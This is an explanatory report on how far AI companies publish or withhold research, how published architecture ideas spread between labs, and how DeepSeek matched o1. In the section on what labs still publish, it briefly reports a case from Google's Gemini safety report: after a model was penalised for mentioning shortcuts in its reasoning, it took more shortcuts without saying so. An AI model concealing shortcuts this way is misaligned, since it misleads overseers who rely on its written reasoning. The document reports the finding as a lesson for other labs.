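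Smaller companies also held back some of their work, although few people regard their models as dangerous. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that ServiceNow, which sells business software, was less likely to publish on technology it was putting into products. When it did publish, it replaced its private data with public data, and it sometimes applied for patents first. The search start-up You.com had applied for a patent on using language models in search, and its chief executive, Richard Socher, thought papers made sense only after a start-up became profitable. Cohere said it held back some data and improvements for both business and safety reasons. Socher attributed the change to ChatGPT, which had shown that selling models could earn far more than writing about them.

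Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, thought the secrecy had already slowed others down. Models that handle both images and text appeared after companies had begun to share less, and Hooker told Hemmadi that the private ones were well ahead of the open ones. The gap was smaller for text-only models, which companies had developed while they were still publishing. This fits the idea that published methods help followers catch up, but followers had also had less time to catch up on the newer image models.

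Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons but told Vincent that individual companies should not be making these decisions. She wanted independent third parties to have a greater say in whether a release made sense. An outside reviewer who could see a model's details could at least judge whether a company was citing safety to cover a business decision.

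### What labs still publish in 2026

Big technology companies still publish many AI papers, but Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that the papers had become less likely to explain how the most advanced models work. The companies' most prominent publications in 2026 fit that description.

Some of the results that labs still publish are mathematical. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. One of its unreleased models had found the core of the algorithm without human input. Mathematicians can check every step of the proof without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. The proof also shows customers, investors and recruits what the company's models can do, as a paper on a new architecture did in 2017, but it doesn't help a rival build such models.

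Companies also publish long reports on how their models behave. When Meta opened API access to Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it published an evaluation report with a section on what two copies of the model say when left to talk to each other (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). Such reports occasionally reveal something about training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without saying so then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other labs can use this finding to avoid the same mistake, but it doesn't show them how to build Gemini.

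Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California lets companies black out trade secrets in what they publish, so a developer can comply without disclosing a model's size, architecture or training method.

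The European Union's AI Act requires somewhat more disclosure. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. They must also document the architecture, the number of parameters and the training compute, but they do not have to publish these details. Regulators can request all of them, and companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to the architecture and the number of parameters.

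## Do companies publish less research than they used to?

Companies publish more AI papers than they did before ChatGPT, and their share of the field's papers has changed little. But they disclose much less about their best models than they used to. A count of papers doesn't show this, because a paper on a minor dataset counts as much as the one that introduced the Transformer. Citations don't show it well either, since they measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers.

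### How many papers companies write

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort the papers by where their authors worked. About a third of the papers had missing or unclear affiliations, so they checked 50 of these by hand for each year and divided the rest in the same proportions as the checked papers. The last column of the table is based on their adjusted counts.

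| Year | Universities only | Companies only | Joint | Share with a company author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,056 | 1,131 | 3,332 | 36% |
| 2022 | 9,553 | 1,266 | 3,985 | 35% |
| 2023 | 14,885 | 1,592 | 5,370 | 32% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | 3,263 | 8,356 | 35% |
| 2025 | 28,541 | 3,911 | 12,380 | 36% |

The number of papers with a company author more than tripled, from about 4,500 to 16,300, roughly in line with the growth of the field. The dip in 2023 is probably chance, because 82% of that year's small sample came from universities. With samples of 50, the 2025 share has an error of about five percentage points either way. If the unclear papers are left out, the share falls slightly, from 38% to 35%.

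Late indexing can also create a false decline. Maganur and Kejriwal found only 12 joint company–university papers among more than 3,000 from December 2025, although such papers usually make up 15–25% of the total. They treated the month as incomplete.

Companies' share of papers at the most selective AI conferences has slipped. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. These conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the number of company papers may still have grown. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers at ten conferences. The share acknowledging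 company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Both declines began before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, so that decision can't have started them.

Estimates of companies' share of AI research depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts industry at 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. It draws on OpenAlex, a free database in which journals supply most of the AI papers, whereas company labs mostly publish at conferences. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that more than 45% of papers at AI conferences involve someone from industry. Gnewuch and Ruas's figure, based on funding, is low because people rarely thank their own employer in a paper's acknowledgements and because their database did not cover NeurIPS. A figure from one of these studies therefore can't be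 meaningfully compared with a later figure from another.

Affiliation errors affect all of these counts. In OpenAlex, the share of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's records. Company rankings also depend on whether subsidiaries are counted separately. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Microsoft Research Asia (612 papers) separately from the rest of Microsoft (407). Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* merges subsidiaries into their parents and compares OpenAlex records for 2021–2025 with the previous five years. In that ranking, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft lead, and several Chinese companies are catching up quickly.

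Newer companies often don't publish at all. Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint on 16 July 2026 about AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. More than half had never published a paper or preprint, according to a news report by Celina Zhao quoted in Roughly Daily. So a few large firms can publish more papers while many small ones publish none. Without a figure for earlier start-ups, this finding doesn't show a decline. Many unicorns also sell products built on other companies' models and may have little research to report.

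Paper counts also miss what companies publish on their own websites. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers 424 web articles and 180 publications that OpenAI released between 2015 and 2025. The web articles, which a database of papers would leave out, include announcements as well as research.

### Papers nobody wrote

Some research is never published because the people who would have written it up took jobs where they publish less. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left a university for industry with people of similar age and field who moved between universities, since people who change jobs may differ from people who stay put.

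Three years after the move, the researchers who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than that group and received more than six times as many patents. The patent increase was from a low base, because few academics patent anything. The chance of receiving any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points.

Between 2001 and 2019, the share of American AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% to 68%, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. If each paper is counted as either industry or university work, the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average university researcher in 2001, and about 22% as many in 2019. Industry's total number of papers still grew because it employed so many more people.

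The 65% drop is weak evidence about publication rules because the job moves took place between 2004 and 2018, when Google and Facebook published freely. People who build products have less time to write and no longer need papers to get tenure. "Industry" here also means every employer outside the universities, including hospitals and banks. Comparing researchers who moved after 2023 with those who moved earlier could show whether the tighter rules made the drop larger, but the data end in 2021.

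Miserocchi and colleagues studied researchers who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. Five years after the move, these researchers published about 46% fewer AI papers than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs, and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. They estimate that these moves reduce AI publications by about 1,050 papers a year. That would be about 9% of the 12,026 papers at Coakley and colleagues' five conferences in 2024, and a smaller share of the papers at the 24 AI conferences that the estimate covers.

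The estimate could be too high or too low, because people about to join a top firm published more and more in the years before the move. If they were working harder to attract an offer, their output would have fallen back anyway, and the estimate is too high. If they were becoming better researchers, they would have kept improving at a university, and the estimate is too low.

Top firms seem to choose people by their papers, though the people they recruit then publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues studied the ICLR conference, which makes its referees' scores public, and compared researchers whose papers were accepted with researchers whose papers were rejected despite similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two.

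### How much influence company papers have

Company papers have long drawn more citations than university papers. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of the industry-funded ones as highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with no declared funding. Their threshold comes from the h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so calculating it separately for each group would inflate the highly cited share of the smallest, and industry-funded papers were only a tenth of the total. They probably do have an advantage, but it may be less than threefold.

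They also found that industry-funded papers were more insular, citing other industry-funded papers more often and unfunded papers less. The preference was small, about 2%, though it had grown. Subject matter may explain some of it. Language processing and computer vision account for 58% of industry-funded papers, and researchers in fields where companies fund a lot of the work will cite a lot of company-funded work. Industry-funded papers also cited recent research more and older research less, as one would expect of teams working on the newest methods.

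The more recent figures point to a decline. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI attributes 17 to industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. But these counts leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google appeared on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the entire industry count, and Microsoft appeared on five. At least part of the fall therefore came from companies publishing with universities instead of alone. The 2024 list may also change as citations build up.

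Citation counts don't separate useful papers from papers about famous products. Anyone who tests GPT-4 is likely to cite its technical report, even though the report does not explain how OpenAI built the model. Citation counts also don't show whether developers used a paper's ideas in later models. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined top firms then wrote fewer papers overall but more AI papers in the most-cited tenth, so company researchers can evidently remain influential while publishing less.

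### The compute divide

Company disclosure matters more when nobody else can do the same research. Besiroglu and colleagues called the gap in computing resources between industry and universities the compute divide. They found that as it grew, all-academic teams became less common in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and academics turned to studying models that companies had already trained.

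Almost none of the recent models in Epoch AI's database of notable models come from universities alone. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies built 87 alone and another five with universities, and one came from a university alone, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, based on advances in performance, historical importance or citations. This favours expensive models, so the list is a poor measure of the rest of academic research. Still, Google alone produced 191 notable models from 2014 to 2025, while the leading universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, produced 26 each.

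A model's performance doesn't depend only on money. A 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI matched xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several tests. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The Allen Institute is unusual because it has a budget for training models but no product to protect.

Working with a company is another way for academics to get access. Joint papers have become more common at conferences since 2017–2018, as *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports. Maganur and Kejriwal asked whether this is more than larger teams would produce by accident. If a is the share of all authors who work at universities and c the share who work at companies, then a paper with k authors picked at random would be joint with probability

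P(k) = 1 − aᵏ − cᵏ

If a quarter of authors worked for companies, for example, and co-authors were matched at random, 76% of five-author papers would be joint. The ratio of the actual share of joint papers to the share this formula predicts stayed between about 0.23 and 0.37 from 2021 to 2025, or between 0.33 and 0.47 with the unclear papers reassigned.

They read this as a sign that the AI boom may be hardening the divide between academia and industry. The low level of collaboration is weak evidence for that, because people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, and researchers at any two universities would also fall far short of random mixing. The trend is more informative. Adjusted for team size, the likelihood that academics wrote with company researchers stayed flat during the years when companies stopped describing their best models.

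### What companies disclose about their best models

In 2020, developers released the training code for about half of notable models. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 and made it fully open source for four, according to Stanford HAI. Some of this change comes from the compute divide, since academic teams release code more often but now build few of the models on the list. Company policy accounts for the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

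Missing figures also distort the statistics that remain. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the largest models may well have kept growing after their developers stopped reporting their size. Outside estimates of training compute, based on the hardware a company uses, kept rising.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of disclosure. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main data sources, states its training compute or explains how it enforces its usage policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models.

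The 18-point fall in one year overstates the decline in disclosure, because the scoring also changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the list. In 2024 every company submitted a report written for the index, and many disclosed information they had never made public. In 2025 six of the 13 companies submitted no report, and the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the 2024 peak partly reflected companies' willingness to submit them.

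Some of the decline is real. AI21 disclosed its training compute in 2024, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but withheld the figure a year later. Among the companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. All six faced the same new questions, so the change in ranking is better evidence of a real decline than the average score.

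However, the index is a poor guide to what rivals can learn. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which had released the weights of their leading models, averaged 30 points, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 40. DeepSeek had published the training figures a competitor would want, but lost points on areas like data sources and social impact, which interest regulators and the public more. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, though few people would consider its models the most capable.

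Company conference papers, by contrast, have come to disclose more. Among all the experimental papers that Coakley and colleagues examined, both company and academic, the share that offered code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. They also checked whether each paper described its data, hardware, software and experimental settings. Papers with a company author did worse on these points than purely academic ones until 2017, but from 2018 they were more often better. Over the whole decade the two groups did about equally well.

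This seems to contradict Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that all-company teams released code less often. But they looked only at papers that presented new models, while Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industrial if one author works at a company. A university project with a single Google co-author therefore counts as industrial, though it probably follows university habits.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that resembles academic research and has little commercial value, so they lose nothing by releasing the code. They did not test this, but it fits how Google DeepMind and ServiceNow handled commercially sensitive research. If companies hold back their commercially sensitive work, the papers they do publish will look better documented each year.

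The decline since 2023 is mainly in how much companies disclose about their research. There is no good evidence that they publish fewer papers overall, although their share of papers at top conferences has fallen, and industry researchers have long written fewer papers each than academics. Companies may be publishing less of the research closest to their products, which matters most to rivals. Nobody outside the companies can check, because papers that internal reviewers block do not appear in any database.

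## Which published ideas do current models use, and who published them?

The large language models that developers have described in detail combine dozens of published ideas, most of which came from other organisations. Google published more of these ideas than any other company until mid-2023. Since then, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published many of the designs that open-weight models share.

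Adoption is better evidence of diffusion than citation counts, which don't show whether developers used a paper's ideas. Adoption here means the documented use of a published innovation in a model that someone else built. Training a large model is expensive, so a company has usually tested a rival's idea before putting it into one.

A company's citation count can be a poor guide to how many of its ideas large language models use. Cottier and colleagues found in 2023 that Google and Microsoft led all companies in both AI publications and citations from 2010 to mid-2023, but Microsoft had published none of the 26 innovations that they traced into large language models. Citation counts also vary by database. Semantic Scholar reports about 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex for the same papers, and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI's papers.

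### The largest models of 2023

Cottier and colleagues took innovations from a survey of language models and looked for the earliest paper that introduced each one. They then checked which innovations appeared in the ten largest documented language models as of June 2023. Their list of 26 consists of the innovations that came at least partly from a company and were used in at least one of those models. It covers architecture, training methods and ways of using a finished model, such as asking it to write out its reasoning.

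| Publisher | Innovations | Uses in the ten models | Uses per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Across the ten models, OpenAI's ideas appeared about a third as often as Google's. But a typical idea from any of the three companies appeared in about four of the models, so Google led because it had published more ideas.

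Google's count of 14 would be lower if the list were less finely divided. Three of its entries come from the Transformer paper, which supplies the general design, the version with an encoder and a decoder, and the original way of marking word order. Two more come from the Wikipedia paper that dropped the encoder. OpenAI is second, but Meta would overtake it if the list did not count putting a few worked examples in a prompt as an innovation.

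The origins are debatable too. Most Transformers now rescale their numbers before each layer instead of after it, which keeps training stable. We credit a 2018 Facebook paper for this because it was the earliest, but Microsoft researchers published a more thorough analysis in 2020. Crediting the more thorough paper instead would have given Microsoft an entry.

None of the ten models was OpenAI's, because GPT-3 was too small by then and the company had disclosed too little about its successors. All 19 uses of OpenAI's ideas were therefore in other developers' models. One of the ten models was Google's own PaLM, which could account for at most 14 of the 55 uses of Google's ideas. The other 41 or more were in other developers' models, though three of those models belonged to Google's sister lab DeepMind.

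OpenAI's ideas came from very few papers. The dataset contains 163 publications from OpenAI, 10,094 from Google and 3,329 from Meta. OpenAI had one innovation on the list for every 33 papers, compared with one for about every 720 at Google and 1,100 at Meta. These ratios are a poor measure of how good the researchers were, because Google and Meta also worked on many subjects unrelated to language models. But they help explain how a company can publish as many papers as before and still withhold much of what its rivals would use, since it only has to hold back a handful of papers.

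### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

To find out how much compute it takes to develop a new method, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Unlike the 2023 list, the catalogue includes many engineering methods for spreading a training run across thousands of chips, which is where Microsoft and Nvidia contributed most.

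Companies published 29 of the 36 and universities seven. The table groups them by publisher and date.

| Publisher | 2014–2019 | 2020–June 2023 | July 2023–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other companies | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
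| Universities | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 14 | 12 | 36 |

None of the 12 innovations after June 2023 came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's last entry is from May 2023. OpenAI's only entry, from July 2022, trains a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text, which is useful for code. Anthropic has no entries.

This looks like the effect of the rules that Google and OpenAI introduced in early 2023, but most of the later entries say little about borrowing. DeepSeek published five of them and used them in its own model, and Meta did the same with two. That leaves five ideas that moved from one organisation to another. Before July 2023 there were 22 such ideas, seven of them from Google. If Google's share had stayed the same, the chance that none of the next five came from Google would be

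(15/22)⁵ ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven. The catalogue is consistent with Google having become less useful to its rivals, but it is far too small to establish it.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek published five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Meta published four of the 24 listed for Llama. Without these nine, 27 borrowed ideas remain, and the largest sources are Google and the universities, with seven each.

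The catalogue also depends on what developers chose to cite. It lists only Llama as using SwiGLU, a small Google improvement to the Transformer. Yet DeepSeek-V3 and most other recent models use it too, according to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author who has documented the designs of well over a hundred models. Developers stop citing an idea once it becomes standard, so a count based on citations will tend to miss the most successful ideas.

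Universities remained useful partly because about half of these innovations took no more compute to develop than training GPT-2. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023), one of the two recent university entries, came from Berkeley. Its method divides a long text among chips arranged in a ring, and each chip works on its own part while passing its keys and values to the next chip. With 32 GPUs, this let the researchers train a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of about 4 million tokens, up from 128,000.

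The other recent entry, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), used much more compute. It compared ways of choosing training text, and Barnett credits it with the practice of ending a training run on the best data. The experiments took about 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% of GPT-3's training compute. Barnett classes the work as academic, but the team included people from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. The compute behind a typical entry has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer of these ideas are likely to come from universities working alone.

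### From publication to a rival's model

For each of six ideas, the table lists the first large, well-documented model from another company to use it. Some other company may have used an idea sooner in a small or secret model.

| Idea | Published by | First large model from another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Google, February 2020 | LLaMA (Meta), February 2023 | 36 months |
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi Technology, February 2021 | PaLM (Google), April 2022 | 14 months |
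| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta), July 2023 | 2 months |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai), February 2026 | 4 months |

After the attention step, each layer of a Transformer processes every token separately. SwiGLU changes this step by computing two versions of the token's numbers and multiplying them together, so one version can turn parts of the other up or down. Google used SwiGLU in PaLM in 2022, a year before Meta did.

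Rotary position embedding encodes a word's position m by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle mθ. Position then affects the match between a query and a key only through the distance between their words. Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, published the method, and Google used it in PaLM, so ideas were moving from China to the leading American labs well before DeepSeek existed. At Meta, Xiong, Liu and colleagues later adapted the rotation for texts of up to 32,768 tokens in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023).

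Grouped-query attention saves memory when people use a model. A Transformer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and it stores the keys and values of every earlier token so that it need not compute them again. Normally each head has its own keys and values, but here a group of heads shares one set. IBM's Granite 4.1, for example, has 64 layers and 32 heads, but stores only eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, each token takes up

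2 × 8 × 128 × 64 × 2 bytes = 256 KiB

A conversation that fills the model's limit of 131,072 tokens needs 32 GiB of memory for keys and values. If each of the 32 heads had its own keys and values, the conversation would need 128 GiB, more than many AI chips can hold.

Multi-head latent attention goes further by storing one short, compressed list of numbers for each token in each layer, from which the model can compute the keys and values for all its heads. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses it and needs about 69 KiB per token, about a quarter of what Granite needs, although Kimi has more than 30 times as many parameters.

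DeepSeek Sparse Attention also reduces computation. A small extra network picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens that look relevant, and the model attends only to those. Multi-token prediction changes training so that the model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

Meta released Llama 2 with grouped-query attention in July 2023, two months after Google's paper on the method, but it may have chosen the design before the paper appeared, since it dates the model's training to between January and July. Google had published a more extreme version in 2019, in which all heads share a single set of keys and values, and engineers at Meta could have arrived at the less extreme version themselves. The dates can show that a company used an idea after publication, but not that it learned the idea from the paper.

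The long gaps are also hard to interpret, because a company can adopt a new architecture only when it trains its next large model. SwiGLU brought a modest gain and was easy to put off. Multi-head latent attention is harder to implement than grouped-query attention, and at first the main evidence for it was DeepSeek's own. Moonshot tried it in a small model in February 2025, two months after DeepSeek had shown with DeepSeek-V3 that it worked at full scale. Six examples, all successes, are not enough to establish a trend in the speed of adoption.

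### The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models are the best place to look for recent borrowing of published ideas. Many are released without a detailed report, according to the summary of Raschka's 2026 PyCon DE talk, *From Scratch to Scale*. But running a model requires its code and settings, which show its architecture whether or not the developer cites anyone. They show much less about the training data or method.

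Raschka's online gallery covered 138 models in early December 2026. According to its tally, *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 96 of them use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 36 use multi-head latent attention or a variant, and 14 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Grouped-query attention, which Google published in 2023, is still the most common design, and many Chinese models use it.

Of the 36 models with latent attention, 30 come from companies other than DeepSeek. The number of companies is a better measure of its spread, because Moonshot alone accounts for seven models, several of which share one design. Besides DeepSeek, six companies in China use it (Moonshot, Z.ai, Ant Group, Baidu, Meituan and Tencent), as do six elsewhere (Mistral in France, Sarvam in India, Motif in South Korea, Sber in Russia, and AMD and Fireworks in the United States). Fireworks barely counts, since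 its model is Moonshot's Kimi K3 with some further training.

Z.ai adopted both latent attention and sparse attention from DeepSeek for GLM-5, and Mistral adopted the general design of DeepSeek-V3 (Raschka 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released in August 2026, combines these DeepSeek methods with Kimi Delta Attention from Moonshot. In most layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a running summary of fixed size, rather like the recurrent networks that the Transformer displaced. The South Korean company Upstage also used it in Solar Open 2, which Raschka (2026) covers in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

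Some of these ideas spread quickly. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, in which several layers share one selection of relevant tokens instead of each making its own. A Tencent model used a similar method ten weeks later, and Mistral Large 4 did nine weeks after that, according to the dates in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

Chinese companies also borrow from American ones. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, compresses each token's numbers before passing them to its experts. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this is essentially the same design as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a method that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024. Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet more directly in its recent Qwen models.

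The large American developers have mostly kept grouped-query attention in their open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Some American developers have combined it with Chinese ideas. Inkling 2 Small, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, feeds the output of earlier blocks of layers into later ones, as Kimi K3 does. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee, controls the output of its attention layers much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next does.

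Google's influence after 2023 is easier to see in its Gemma models than in Barnett's catalogue. Trinity Large places its normalization steps, which keep the numbers in the network at a steady size, much as Gemma 3 does. Some versions of Gemma 4 save memory by letting later layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones, and Mistral Large 4 now does something similar. These similarities may instead come from a common source or from independent work. But anyone can inspect Gemma's open weights, so Google still shares design ideas even when it publishes less about Gemini.

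The newest shared ideas in attention, the part of the architecture that has changed most, now come mainly from Chinese companies. The sources for the rest of the architecture are more mixed, and the foundation is still largely Google's. The gallery somewhat favours Chinese ideas, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models and are therefore overrepresented among both the sources and the users of these ideas.

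Labs' use of each other's designs has probably affected capabilities less than the amount of borrowing suggests. Raschka concluded from the models of early 2026 that many different architectures work well, and that differences in ability more likely come from training data and methods. Most of the recent designs reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. MiniMax's M2.5, which used plain grouped-query attention and none of the newer efficiency techniques, was the most popular open-weight model during that period on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models.

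### What the counts leave out

Neither dataset covers closed models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have made important discoveries since 2023 that no list can include, and they may also use DeepSeek's methods without anyone outside being able to tell.

OpenAI's gpt-oss partly shows which published ideas a closed company uses. Raschka lists six main changes from GPT-2 to gpt-oss: rotary position embedding, SwiGLU, mixture-of-experts layers, grouped-query attention, a limit on how many earlier tokens some layers can attend to, and a simpler normalisation method. Other organisations had published at least five of the six. But OpenAI knew that rivals would examine the model closely, and it may have left out its best unpublished methods.

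Barnett's catalogue covers only pretraining, which also makes OpenAI look less influential. Three of OpenAI's five entries on the 2023 list are methods used after pretraining: training a model to follow instructions, training it on human judgements of its answers, and putting examples in the prompt. Barnett excludes these and the methods behind reasoning models. OpenAI's drop from five entries to one therefore partly reflects a change in what the researchers counted.

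Published ideas that failed don't appear in either dataset. The 2023 list includes only innovations that at least one of the ten models used, and Barnett started from two successful models and worked backwards. Neither dataset can show how likely a published idea is to be adopted, or how much compute companies spent testing rivals' ideas that didn't work. A published failure can also spare rivals an expensive experiment, but looking at which ideas their models use doesn't reveal that benefit.

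## How do rivals learn what is kept secret, and how long does a lead last?

Rivals can learn a lot about an unpublished method from the product a company sells. They see what the model can do, so they know the method is worth looking for, and they can train their own models on its answers. They can also work out the method themselves, hire someone who knows it, or come across a leak. The clearest example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI kept its method secret, and four months later DeepSeek published one that worked about as well.

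### What o1 gave away

OpenAI released two early versions of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Both write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published a chart of scores on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason, but the compute axes had no numbers. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

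OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, rewards or data used to train the model. It showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the full reasoning blocked the easiest way to copy the model, distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the replies. The weaker model can learn facts and style from final answers, but it needs the reasoning itself to learn how to reason.

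So rivals knew that the approach worked and that more compute would keep improving it, but they didn't know what to reward. At least two guesses were plausible, because OpenAI had published research in 2023 on rewarding each correct step of a solution, and DeepMind's game-playing programs had searched through trees of possible moves. DeepSeek tried both and could not make either work at scale.

### What R1 added

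DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. The simplest experiment in the paper, R1-Zero, began with a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained only to predict text. The researchers gave it problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody wrote examples of good reasoning for it or judged its replies.

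The algorithm, GRPO, was DeepSeek's own simplification of one that OpenAI had published in 2017. DeepSeek had published it in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the words of the correct answers more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely. The older algorithm needed a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing, and GRPO uses the group's average instead.

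During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

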